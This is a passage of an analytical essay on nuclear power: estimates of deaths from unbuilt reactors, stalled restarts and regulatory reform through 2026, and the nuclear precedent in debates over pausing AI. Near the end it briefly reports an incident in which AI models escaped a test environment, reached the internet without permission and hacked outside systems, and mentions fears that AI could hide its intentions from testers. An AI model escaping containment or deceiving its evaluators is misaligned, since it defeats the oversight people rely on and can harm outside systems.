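- **Linear:** From 1985 to 2015 the world keeps adding 30 gigawatts of reactors a year, the average for 1984 to 1986. The extra reactors produce 69,000 terawatt-hours, all of which replaces coal, and prevent about 4.2 million deaths.
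- **Accelerating:** Construction keeps speeding up as it did from 1960 to 1976. The extra reactors produce 186,000 terawatt-hours, replace all the world's coal power by about 2000 and then start on gas, and prevent 9.5 million deaths.

The accelerating version has reactors supplying 66 percent of the world's electricity in 2015. That is hard to take seriously as a forecast, and Lang concedes in a note that such complete replacement is unlikely. Lang points out that France reached 75 percent, but France had a state monopoly, little fuel of its own and neighbors who bought its surplus electricity.

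Lang's argument about costs is weaker still. Until about 1967, the cost of building a reactor in the United States fell by about 23 percent each time the world doubled its nuclear capacity. It then began to rise steeply. Lang calculates that if the early trend had continued, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015, less than a third of the price of a gas plant. But a reactor's steam turbine, generator and cooling equipment are much like a coal plant's, and would alone cost most of that $349. The early trend also includes the years when General Electric and Westinghouse were selling reactors at a loss.

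The linear version doesn't need such an implausible assumption, but its death rate is a problem. Lang uses 60 deaths per terawatt-hour, a world average that includes China and India. Most of the missing reactors would have been in rich democracies, where coal plants were cleaner and still improving. The table keeps Lang's 69,000 terawatt-hours and changes only what the reactors replace.

| What the missing reactors would have replaced | Deaths prevented |
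|---|---|
| Coal, at Lang's 60 per terawatt-hour | 4.1 million |
| Coal, at the European rate of 24.6 | 1.7 million |
| Half coal and half gas, at European rates | 0.95 million |
| Gas only | 0.19 million |
| Wind, solar or hydropower without accidents | almost none |

The same caution applies to the estimate by Poberejsky and Gex that continued nuclear growth after Three Mile Island would have prevented 2.3 million early deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 42 deaths per million tons. Coal plants in the 1980s may have been that deadly, since few had scrubbers, but by 2023 their rate was closer to 2 deaths per million tons.

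#### Coal, gas or nothing?

A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened without the event in question, and this one has two unknowns. One is what the extra reactors would have replaced. The other is how many of them anyone would have built. The toll of the halt is

deaths = E × s × (d − n)

where E is the missing electricity, s is the share of it that fear and excessive regulation prevented, d is the death rate of whatever people used instead, and n is nuclear power's own rate.

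The value of d depends on which fuel replaced nuclear power, and that varied by place and period. Denmark and Tennessee burned coal, and Italy burned mostly oil and gas. American utilities that wanted a large new plant usually chose between a reactor and a coal plant in the 1970s and 1980s, but from the 1990s they chose gas.

Many of the cancelled American reactors would have served demand that never appeared, so possibly nothing replaced them. Building them would still have saved lives. A finished reactor's fuel costs so little that operators run it before almost any other plant, so even an unneeded reactor, though a bad investment, would have reduced the power generated from coal and oil.

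Most of those lives would have been saved in the earlier years. By the American averages above, a reactor that replaced coal would have prevented about 170 deaths a year in the early 2000s and fewer than 20 in 2020. An estimate that applies a single death rate to forty years of missing output therefore overstates recent deaths and probably understates deaths in the 1980s.

#### If cost would have stopped them anyway

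The value of s depends on why building stopped. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst and a critic of nuclear power since the 1970s, argues that the accidents changed nothing because investors had already lost confidence before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (Lovins 2022). The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania also attributes the more recent American decline to two causes, both related to price.

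If Lovins is right, s is close to zero, because a calmer public would not have prevented the deaths from coal smoke. His account fits the United States, where reactor orders collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, better than the rest of the world, where Csereklyei found that construction fell after Chernobyl.

Price can't be cleanly separated from regulation, though. The Cato Institute points out that if reactors have to cost this much to be acceptably safe, even a carbon tax of the usual size would not persuade investors to choose them over gas, but if the high cost comes from needless rules or poor design and construction, it could fall. Evidence from the 1970s and 1980s suggests that both necessary and avoidable costs contributed, so s for the United States lies somewhere in between, and nobody has a good way to measure it. With s at one half and an even mixture of coal and gas,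 Lang's linear scenario gives fewer than half a million deaths, about a ninth of the published figure.

Blaming all the coal deaths on missing reactors also assumes that coal plants could not have polluted less. Governments could have prevented many of these deaths without building new reactors. Scrubbers cost a few hundred dollars per kilowatt, compared with several thousand for a nuclear plant, and American coal deaths fell by more than 95 percent between the early 2000s and 2020 through pollution rules, cheaper gas and plant closures.

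This is why the death toll from closing a working reactor is much more certain than the toll from not building one. When Germany or the Tennessee Valley Authority closed reactors, E was known, the construction money was already spent, and researchers could observe which other plants ran harder. For reactors that utilities never built, all three are guesses. Those reactors would very probably have saved lives, since some would certainly have replaced coal, but the published totals are only as reliable as the values they use for E, s and d.

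### What belongs on the other side

More reactors would have meant more accidents. Lang's linear scenario adds about 8,700 reactor-years, which implies roughly two more meltdowns at the historical rate of one per 4,000 or so reactor-years. If each killed as many people as the top of Cardis's range for Chernobyl, the two would kill about 76,000. That is far fewer than the 1.7 million deaths from coal at the European rate. It is also fewer than the 190,000 from gas, but close enough that anyone comparing nuclear with gas should count the accidents.

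Nuclear accidents and fossil fuels also do harm that death counts leave out. According to Marginal Revolution, the emergency response and cleanup after Chernobyl involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion, and the accident consumed 22 percent of Belarus's national budget in 1991. Kharecha and Hansen cite estimates that fossil fuels cause about ten serious illnesses for every death, compared with about three for nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, takes their risk seriously but warns that attention to them may hide the "insidious villain" of air pollution.

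Two recent studies raise the possibility that reactors harm people living nearby even without accidents. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants in the United States* (2026) found higher cancer death rates in counties closer to working plants from 2000 to 2018. *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts, USA* found more cancer near plants, but the difference almost disappeared beyond 25 kilometres.

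If reactors caused these cancers, the nuclear rate of 0.03 would be much too low. But both studies measured distance from plants, not radiation, and the first states that it cannot establish cause. The Massachusetts study found raised rates of many unrelated cancers, including lung cancer and melanoma, which are usually attributed to smoking and sunlight. Normal releases also add very little to the radiation people receive from natural sources. The cause is more likely some other difference between people who live near plants and people who do not, though it would be worth measuring the doses to check.

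Nuclear waste has caused almost no deaths so far. But it stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so the risk falls mainly on people who get none of the electricity, and a rate based on past deaths cannot include that risk.

Weapons proliferation is the hardest item to count, and Kharecha and Hansen left it out because the uncertainty was too large. The technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so each new country with a nuclear industry may raise the chance of a nuclear war. If, for illustration, a larger industry had raised the chance of a war killing ten million people by one percentage point, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths. That would be significant next to the lives saved if the reactors replaced gas, but small if they replaced coal. However, most of the missing reactors were in countries that already had nuclear weapons or had reactors under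 international inspection. AI Impacts similarly argues that fear of proliferation cannot explain why a country that already has the bomb would refuse to build power plants.

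## Attempts to restart nuclear building, 2001–2026

Any estimate of the lives lost because reactors weren't built depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under governments friendlier to nuclear power. Several governments became friendlier after 2001, which allows a partial test. In the United States, both parties supported nuclear power, and utilities applied to build 28 reactors, two of which are now running.

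### Fourteen licenses and two reactors

In 2005 Congress addressed much of what had frightened utilities in the 1980s. It offered a tax credit for electricity from the first new plants, federal guarantees for up to 80 percent of a project's cost, and insurance against delays caused by regulators or lawsuits. The NRC had also replaced its two separate permits with a combined license, which lets a company build a plant and run it if the finished plant matches the approved design. This was meant to prevent a repeat of Shoreham, whose owner finished the reactor before learning whether it would be allowed to run it.

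Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen reactors at eight sites. Owners never started building ten of them. In 2017 they abandoned two others, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, after spending more than $9 billion. The remaining two were at Plant Vogtle in Georgia.

When Vogtle's owners received their license in February 2012, they expected to pay about $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The first opened in July 2023 and the second in April 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, the project finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget. That makes the owners' bill about $31 billion. After Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, went bankrupt and abandoned its fixed-price contract, its parent company paid the owners $3.7 billion. The total is nearly $35 billion with that payment included.

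### What stopped the other twelve

The NRC had approved all fourteen reactors, so licensing refusals do not explain why twelve were never completed. Strict rules may still have made them too expensive. In 2009, for example, the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash, and Westinghouse had to redesign the building around a reactor that the agency had already certified. But other things changed in those years too.

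Cheap gas was one obstacle to new reactors. Drillers learned to extract gas from shale, and the average American price fell from $8.86 per million British thermal units in 2008 to $2.75 in 2012. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million units for each megawatt-hour, so its fuel cost per megawatt-hour fell from about $62 to $19. Reactors that had looked competitive when their owners applied for licenses no longer did by the time the licenses were issued.

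Demand for electricity also stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis. transhumanist_atom_understander argues that this did more damage than gas, because a utility that expects no growth has no reason to build. But utilities still needed new plants. American coal plants' output fell by more than half between the early 2000s and 2020, and other sources had to replace about as much electricity as 150 large reactors produce. Flat demand reduced the need for new plants, but gas, wind and solar power met it instead of nuclear because they were cheaper.

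Fukushima mattered less than either in the United States. It ended one project directly, since the main investor in two planned Texas reactors wrote off its stake five weeks after the accident, and the plant's prospective Japanese partner was the company that owned Fukushima. The accident also made it politically harder for the Obama administration to expand its support for nuclear power. But the NRC licensed Vogtle eleven months after the accident, over its chairman's dissent. Some projects had failed before the accident. In October 2010 Constellation Energy withdrew from a planned third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, the plant in the 1971 court ruling, because it thought the fee for the federal loan guarantee was too high.

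The problems at Vogtle and Summer, where construction did begin, had other causes. Westinghouse started work before it had finished the detailed design. A factory in Louisiana delivered defective prefabricated sections, and the builders had to train thousands of workers in nuclear construction, which Americans had hardly done for thirty years. The chief executive of Summer's main owner later went to prison for misleading investors about the project's progress.

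Western Europe had similar trouble, which suggests that a long gap in building was itself a cause. France had a state utility, a government that supported nuclear power and little cheap gas, but it had not started a reactor for 16 years when EDF began one at Flamanville in 2007. EDF planned to spend €3.3 billion and finish in five years. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, at a cost of €13.2 billion before interest. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, which has the same design, took from 2005 to 2023 to build. China had never stopped building reactors, and it finished its first ones of the Vogtle design in 2018, also several years late. So the new designs explain part of the delay, and lost skills and suppliers probably explain much of the rest.

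Cheap gas also led owners to close operating reactors. American owners shut 13 between 2013 and 2022, mostly because the reactors could not compete or were not worth repairing. By then wind and solar power had become rivals too. *Sources to Nuclear is not the Solution* (2024), the notes to a book by the physicist and nuclear critic M. V. Ramana, cites a 2021 estimate by Lazard that power from a new American nuclear plant cost over four times as much as power from new wind turbines or large solar plants. That comparison leaves out the storage or backup that wind and solar need, but a utility deciding what to build next would still take it into account.

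### Repeals and construction in other countries

In mid-2026 Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, called the nuclear phase-out close to "a relic of the past" and named Spain as arguably the last country maintaining one. Spain plans to close four of its seven reactors by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2035. Policy is moving away from phase-outs, as the magazine says, but its assessment includes announcements as well as laws, and far fewer countries have started building reactors.

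Sweden has had the most time to build since reversing its policy. In June 2010, thirty years after the referendum, its parliament voted by 174 to 172 to lift the ban on new reactors, letting owners replace old ones at existing sites. The state utility, Vattenfall, applied to do so in 2012 but shelved the plan as electricity prices fell. In the decade after the ban ended, owners retired four of the country's ten reactors because cheap power and a tax on nuclear capacity had made them unprofitable. In late 2023 parliament removed the limit of ten reactors, and in 2025 it agreed to lend builders money and guarantee them a price for their electricity. Vattenfall is now planning small reactors at its Ringhals site, but nobody has begun building one.

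#### After the 2022 energy crisis

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made European gas scarce and expensive, and governments reconsidered reactors they were about to close. Belgium was due to complete its nuclear phase-out in 2025 under a 2003 law, but in March 2022 its government decided to keep two of its seven reactors for ten more years. On May 15, 2025, parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8 and allowed new reactors. The other five reactors closed anyway, two of them after the repeal, because their owner had spent years preparing to shut them. Germany's last three reactors had closed in 2023 for much the same reason.

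In Taiwan, a government elected in 2016 promised to end nuclear power by 2025. On May 13, 2025, the opposition majority in the legislature voted to let reactors run for up to 20 years beyond their 40-year licenses. Four days later the last reactor, at Maanshan, reached the end of its license and shut down. In an August referendum about 74 percent of voters supported restarting it if regulators found it safe, but the measure failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The debate has continued, partly because the island imports almost all its fuel by sea.

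The World Bank had lent money for a nuclear plant only once, to Italy in 1959, and since 2013 had publicly refused to finance any. In June 2025 its board agreed to support life extensions for existing reactors, improvements to the grids around them, and work toward small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The change matters mainly to poorer countries, which cannot easily borrow enough to build a reactor.

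#### Countries still deciding

Italy passed a law in 2009 that allowed reactors again, but in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 percent of voters chose to repeal the program. In 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would let the government write new rules for nuclear power. A law would only be a first step, because Italy has no plant to reopen, no operator with recent experience and no chosen site.

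Switzerland's ten-year moratorium expired in 2000 as planned, but 58 percent of voters approved an outright ban on new reactors in 2017. The ban allows the country's four working reactors to keep running. In August 2025 the government asked parliament to lift the ban, and a trade magazine expects this to happen soon, though opponents can force another referendum. Denmark's 1985 resolution against nuclear power was still in force when the government announced in May 2025 that it would study small modular reactors.

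Among the countries that turned away from nuclear power after 2011, Japan has gone furthest in returning to it. In 2023 it let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting the time they had spent shut down. Its 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of reducing reliance on nuclear power as far as possible, and officials have since proposed replacing up to 14 reactors by 2040. The company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in January 2026. All the additional nuclear electricity so far has come from plants that Japan had before the accident.

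South Korea is the clearest case of a phase-out reversal that led quickly to construction. President Moon Jae-in announced the phase-out in 2017, and his successor cancelled it in 2022. The regulator approved two suspended reactors at Shin Hanul in September 2024, and work began. In the intervening years, Korean companies had finished older orders at home and built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, so the industry still had its engineers and suppliers.

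### Approval returned, and so did customers

American opinion did not track construction in this period. In Gallup polls, 46 percent of Americans favored nuclear power in 2001 and 62 percent in 2010, the year Constellation gave up on Calvert Cliffs. Support fell to 44 percent in 2016, when gas was cheap, and rose to 61 percent in 2025. Most of the planned reactors were abandoned when people approved of them or had no strong view. In Japan, a newspaper poll in February 2023 found a majority in favor of restarting reactors for the first time since the Fukushima accident, more than seven years after the first reactor restarted.

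Data centers for AI have led utilities to expect growing demand for the first time since 2008. Their owners want power around the clock and can pay more than a town's utility can. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy over 800 megawatts from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google agreed to buy power from small reactors designed by Kairos Power, the first due by 2030. Amazon is working with X-energy on more than 5 gigawatts by 2039.

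The Three Mile Island deal is the most solid of these, because the plant exists. The others depend on designs that nobody has yet built commercially. In 2023 NuScale cancelled six small reactors in Idaho because costs had risen and it could not sign up enough customers, even though the project had federal support and was far along in licensing. A rich buyer can solve the shortage of customers but not the rising costs, though it may be willing to pay for the expensive early units that make later ones cheaper.

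According to the Carnegie Endowment, new reactors are at least a decade from large-scale use even if everything goes to plan. Some use high-assay fuel, which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel, and American plants were not yet producing it when the institute wrote. Engineers and skilled workers are scarce. The United States also has no permanent storage site for nuclear waste, so a town that accepts a small reactor may have to keep its spent fuel indefinitely.

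The Breakthrough Institute's *Breakthrough Journal* lists the American projects under construction in 2026: two Kairos reactors in Tennessee, a TerraPower plant in Wyoming, and about half a dozen government-backed demonstration reactors in Idaho. All are small, and several are behind schedule. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that three advanced reactors had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by July 4, as President Trump had asked, but that is still far from selling electricity.

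Large reactors have made less progress. Trump wants ten under construction by 2030, but Breakthrough Journal doubts that work will start anywhere by then except at the abandoned South Carolina site. The utilities Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority expect the next reactor of Vogtle's design to cost more than Vogtle's did, despite predictions that it would be up to 30 percent cheaper. The Tennessee Valley Authority thinks TerraPower's design would cost about two thirds as much. That estimate may be too low, since nobody has finished a TerraPower reactor, and utilities ordered large reactors in the 1960s on similar hopes. Trump also wants to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, which would take about 12 large reactors a year, more than twice the average pace of 1973–1987.

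### Rewriting the American rules

The current reforms began with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. It required the NRC to change its mission statement so that the agency would consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. It also cut fees for developers of new reactor designs and helped the agency hire. *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald 2026) reports that the NRC had completed 33 of the 36 tasks the act set.

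President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any new reactor and the same time to revise its regulations. It also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The order justified these changes by noting that the country had authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and that only two authorized since then were operating. It blames the NRC for this difference, but the NRC had licensed fourteen reactors, and utilities chose not to build most of them.

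Licensing has become faster. TerraPower received its construction permit in March 2026 after 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, and Greenwald expects two other projects to take 17 and 18.5 months. She credits ordinary improvements such as disciplined project management. Breakthrough Journal gives more credit to the new mission statement and to pressure from the White House. Both explanations fit the dates, but licensing sped up before most of the new rules existed.

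Vogtle's owners applied for a license in March 2008 and waited almost four years for it. An 18-month limit would have saved them about two and a half of the sixteen years it took to open both reactors. Delay in those years also cost them the least, because they had not yet borrowed most of the money. Faster licensing would do more for small reactors, for which a few years of fees and salaries are a larger share of the cost.

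The NRC is also removing rules, which it has rarely done. It has added expiry dates to some outdated or seldom used regulations. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) describes the end of the 2009 aircraft impact requirement, which the agency decided was not needed for adequate protection. An earlier proposal to drop the requirement drew so many objections that the agency withdrew the proposal and started again.

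Other changes affect public hearings and the panel of outside safety experts, the two checks that Congress strengthened after the dispute over Fermi 1. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 starts contested hearings while the staff are still reviewing an application, and aims to finish most within about a year (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*). A separate rule ends the panel's mandatory review of license renewals (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*). A bill would also let the panel skip any application with nothing new in it (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). A House committee approved that bill and five others unanimously in September. Few people object to fewer reviews of familiar designs, but it is harder to settle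 who decides that a design is familiar, and the bill sensibly leaves that to the panel.

#### The end of ALARA

In July 2026 the NRC proposed new radiation rules. To the surprise of some critics, it kept the linear no-threshold model, concluding that no alternative was ready for use. But it proposed to drop ALARA, the principle that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable," arguing that inspectors and companies had come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible."

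*NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) describes the rules that would replace it. The limit for workers would stay at 5 rem a year. Companies would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below the limit, companies could refuse a further precaution by showing that it cost too much. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price, which is almost the same, after inflation, as the $1,000 it set for plant releases in 1975. At one cancer per 2,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million per cancer prevented.

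So the proposal mostly takes a method the NRC already used for releases and extends it to workers' doses. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, an Associated Press report (McDermott, 2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that ALARA also allowed companies to weigh costs. He would improve the rule rather than abolish it. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replies that designers of new reactors cannot tell how much shielding will count as reasonable. He expects little change at existing plants, whose owners have followed ALARA for decades and have their own reasons to keep doses low.

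The most persuasive objection concerns the dose limit for workers. International experts recommend an average of no more than 2 rem a year. The NRC decided years ago not to adopt that figure, partly because American workers already received less. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, suggests that the country may need to follow the international advice if ALARA is dropped. If ALARA helped keep doses low, the agency cannot drop it and still cite low doses as a reason for the higher limit.

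The proposal would also raise a standard for radioactive releases to the air, from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's fence. The increase is about 5 percent of what Americans receive from natural sources. Under the linear model, someone who received 25 millirem a year for 70 years would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of getting cancer from it, compared with 1 in 2,900 at 10 millirem. Actual neighbors live farther away and would receive much less.

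Some reformers want to raise the general limit for the public as well, from 100 to 500 millirem a year. Breakthrough Journal defends this by arguing that both doses are far below those at which anyone could detect extra cancers. But these are yearly doses, and a person who received 500 millirem every year for 70 years would accumulate 35 rem, above the roughly 10 rem at which researchers begin to find an effect. A dose spread over a lifetime may well do less harm than the same dose received at once, but defenders of the higher limit would have to show that.

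The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC, by contrast, asked for comments on its radiation rule, and said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months. The full rewrite has missed the order's November 2026 deadline, since Greenwald does not expect the rule for the smallest reactors until early 2027.

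#### Independence

Several supporters of reform worry more about who controls the regulator than about any single rule. Trump removed a former NRC chairman, and the White House now reviews the agency's rules before it publishes them. Third Way, a centrist think tank that supports nuclear power, argues that this undermines the agency's independence and Congress's role in directing it. *Making Nuclear Regulatory Reform Durable*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, says reports of political pressure have hurt staff morale and warns that a later administration could reverse rules adopted in a partisan way.

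Breakthrough Journal argues that public confidence has survived the past year of reforms without an outcry. That is true so far, but it is weak evidence that confidence will last, because the Atomic Energy Commission also kept public support for most of the 1960s and lost it when people learned what it had withheld. For investors, the risk that the rules will be reversed may matter more than their content, because a reactor ordered under one president will open under another. Loosening the rules and then tightening them again could lead to back-fits like those of the 1970s.

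### How long the rejections lasted

The table shows how long each country took to make its first formal step back toward nuclear power after rejecting it, and what builders were doing there in 2026.

| Country | Rejection | First formal step back | Years | New reactors under construction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | De facto halt after 1978 | First new construction license, 2012 | 34 | One power plant and several test reactors |
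| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | Law allowing replacements, 2010 | 30 | None |
| Denmark | Resolution of parliament, 1985 | Study of small reactors, 2025 | 40 | None |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | Law of 2009, which voters undid in 2011 | 22 | None |
| Belgium | Phase-out law, 2003 | Repeal, 2025 | 22 | None |
| Japan | Reactors idle after 2011 | First restart, 2015 | 4 | Two, both begun before 2011 |
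| Taiwan | Government policy, 2016 | Law allowing longer lives, 2025 | 9 | None |
| South Korea | Government policy, 2017 | New government's policy, 2022 | 5 | Two restarted after the reversal |
| Switzerland | Ban approved by voters, 2017 | Government bill, 2025 | 8 | None |

Most of the short rejections of nuclear power were recent policies adopted by ministers, while most of the long ones began with a referendum or a vote in parliament. This pattern is partly a coincidence of timing, because the 2022 energy crisis and the growth of data centers reached every country at once, however long its ban had lasted. But Japan and South Korea also had less to rebuild, because Japan had reactors on standby and South Korea's builders were still at work.

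In the other countries, legal permission was the easiest part to restore. Sweden is the clearest example. For more than a decade it had reactors, trained operators, approved sites and a legal right to build, but its utility still waited until the state offered loans and a guaranteed price. France never banned reactors, yet it took 17 years to build one. Someone has to bear the risk that the first reactor after a long gap will cost two or three times its budget, and so far that has nearly always been taxpayers or electricity customers.

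## The nuclear precedent in the debate over pausing AI

Countries that gave up on reactors have found it hard to start again, and critics of an AI pause expect the same trouble with AI. But some of the first people to bring nuclear power into this debate wanted to slow AI down, and they treated the long halt as encouraging.

### Evidence that people can refuse a technology

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published an essay asking people who feared advanced AI to seriously consider slowing it down. Many of them thought the idea was hopeless because nobody would give up such a valuable technology. Grace replied with a list of valuable technologies, including nuclear power, that people had developed slowly or not at all.

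Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger then studied nuclear power alongside geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Human challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

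These benefits were a weaker temptation than they appear, because many would have gone to people other than the utilities. A utility that builds a reactor instead of a coal plant saves the lives of people downwind but isn't paid for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to a strong temptation, and it expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create. American utilities in 1975 also had about twice the spare capacity they needed, so they gave up little by not ordering reactors. Zwentendorf and Shoreham are better evidence, because opponents prevailed even though both plants were finished and cheap to run.

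Geoengineering also shows how fragile a taboo can be when it depends on a small group of scientists. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. Such a taboo would be much harder to establish in AI research because the field is already large and full of people who have staked their careers on it.

### The six-month letter and the fear of a permanent pause

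In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. They cited earlier pauses on human cloning and on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but did not cite nuclear power.

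Critics of the letter cited the nuclear precedent instead. Later in 2023, Matthew Barnett described three ways an AI pause could become indefinite, two of them modeled on nuclear power.

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could keep extending a pause that they had meant to be short. Barnett's example is Germany's three-month moratorium of 2011.
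- They could tighten the rules until hardly anyone can afford to comply. His example is American nuclear power, whose capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This could include a ban that lasted fifteen years. The range is a personal judgment with no calculation behind it.

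Both nuclear examples are weaker precedents for an AI pause than they seem. The German moratorium undid a recent extension, so Merkel's government was returning to an earlier policy that had decades of support. Germany shows that a pause can become permanent when a large movement already wants it to, a narrower lesson than Barnett's. In the United States, weak demand stopped reactor orders before the rules made reactors unaffordable. AI developers have no shortage of demand, so rules alone would have to halt development.

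Barnett's better argument is about how a pause would end. Many people who want a pause fear that an advanced AI system could hide its intentions even from someone examining it closely. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove such a system safe within decades, so if regulators required proof, a temporary pause would continue by default. Japan's nuclear halt ended because engineers could specify what a safe reactor needed, such as protection against a wave of a given height and backup power that would survive it. Nobody can yet write a similar list for an AI system that might deceive its testers.

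Supporters of a pause accept this but draw the opposite conclusion, that building a system is reckless if no one can tell whether it is safe. Some of them want permanent rules that allow any system its developer can show to be safe, rather than a permanent halt. Barnett disagrees because he expects advanced AI to be fairly safe by default, and nuclear history can't settle whether he is right. He points out that GPT-4 already understood and followed most of ordinary morality.

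Barnett also argued that a long pause would require a worldwide police state, since any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. The AI researcher Nora Belrose worried that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny".

In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom worried more about opinion than enforcement. He feared a "permafrost" in which AI became so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, and society never developed it. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He also said that people should become slightly more concerned about AI, but no more than that.

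Bostrom didn't want to wait too long for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, partly because of the other dangers humanity might face. Suppose people will eventually have to deal with dangerous versions of synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence. If superintelligence comes last, they have to survive all three dangers in turn. If it comes first and goes well, it could help them handle the other two. Bostrom conceded that this argument leaves out the time people need to prepare for AI, which a pause is supposed to provide.

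### Fifty years without dystopia

Heninger answered these warnings in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He imagined telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant begun in the United States after that would be finished until 2023. The person would probably have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. The economy grew somewhat more slowly than it might have, and other industries kept innovating.

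Heninger thinks people who predict disaster without AI are making the same mistake. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 20 percent, but the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI at over 50 percent. Heninger agrees that engineered diseases and stagnating economies are real problems, but doesn't think they bring the chance of catastrophe close to 50 percent.

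Heninger also denies that a ban would need a global police state. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when rules destroy such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. Countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training the leading AI models takes a lot of equipment that governments can track. He expects progress in algorithms to slow too, once money and talented people move to other industries.

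The nuclear case partly supports this, since American society did get by without new reactors. But some of the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal plants, whose smoke kills people, and Heninger's essay does not count those deaths. A critic of an AI pause can argue that a pause risks the same kind of harm, because a society can lose a great many lives without appearing to collapse.

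The halt was also far from global. France, Japan and South Korea kept building after Chernobyl, and China built steadily from the 1990s. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that a single country can decline a technology but weak evidence that the whole world can. Heninger's other examples include biological weapons, which almost every country has renounced by treaty, though he acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept making them.

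His list also leaves out bans that failed. Governments have had little success in stopping people from making recreational drugs or copying music, both of which can be done cheaply and out of sight. Whether AI is more like drugs or reactors depends on how long it needs large data centers. Finally, most people now over 40 would die during a fifty-year pause, and if advanced AI could have cured what killed them, muddling along would be a poor description of the result.

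### Preventing the accident

A third group reads the history as a reason to prevent accidents. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its competitors. It therefore opposed plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. On this view, safety work protects the industry from the public's reaction, and people who want AI to advance quickly should be the first to pay for it.

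CNAS cites one statistical analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and another that found countries were over 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. Both figures are well above Csereklyei's estimates. American reactor orders had collapsed and Austria had voted against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, so avoiding accidents would not have been enough to protect the industry.

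Chernobyl did matter in Italy, though, and Fukushima in Germany. If the same is true of AI, an American company's own care gives it limited protection, because a careless company abroad could still turn the public against all AI companies. This makes the CNAS argument a better case for common safety standards than for any one country's safety institute.

Small accidents may also matter. Three Mile Island exposed people nearby to very little radiation, but it changed American politics within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into outside systems. A CNAS commentary called the incident a warning shot.

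### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies the worry about waiting too long by calculating when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they will live. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

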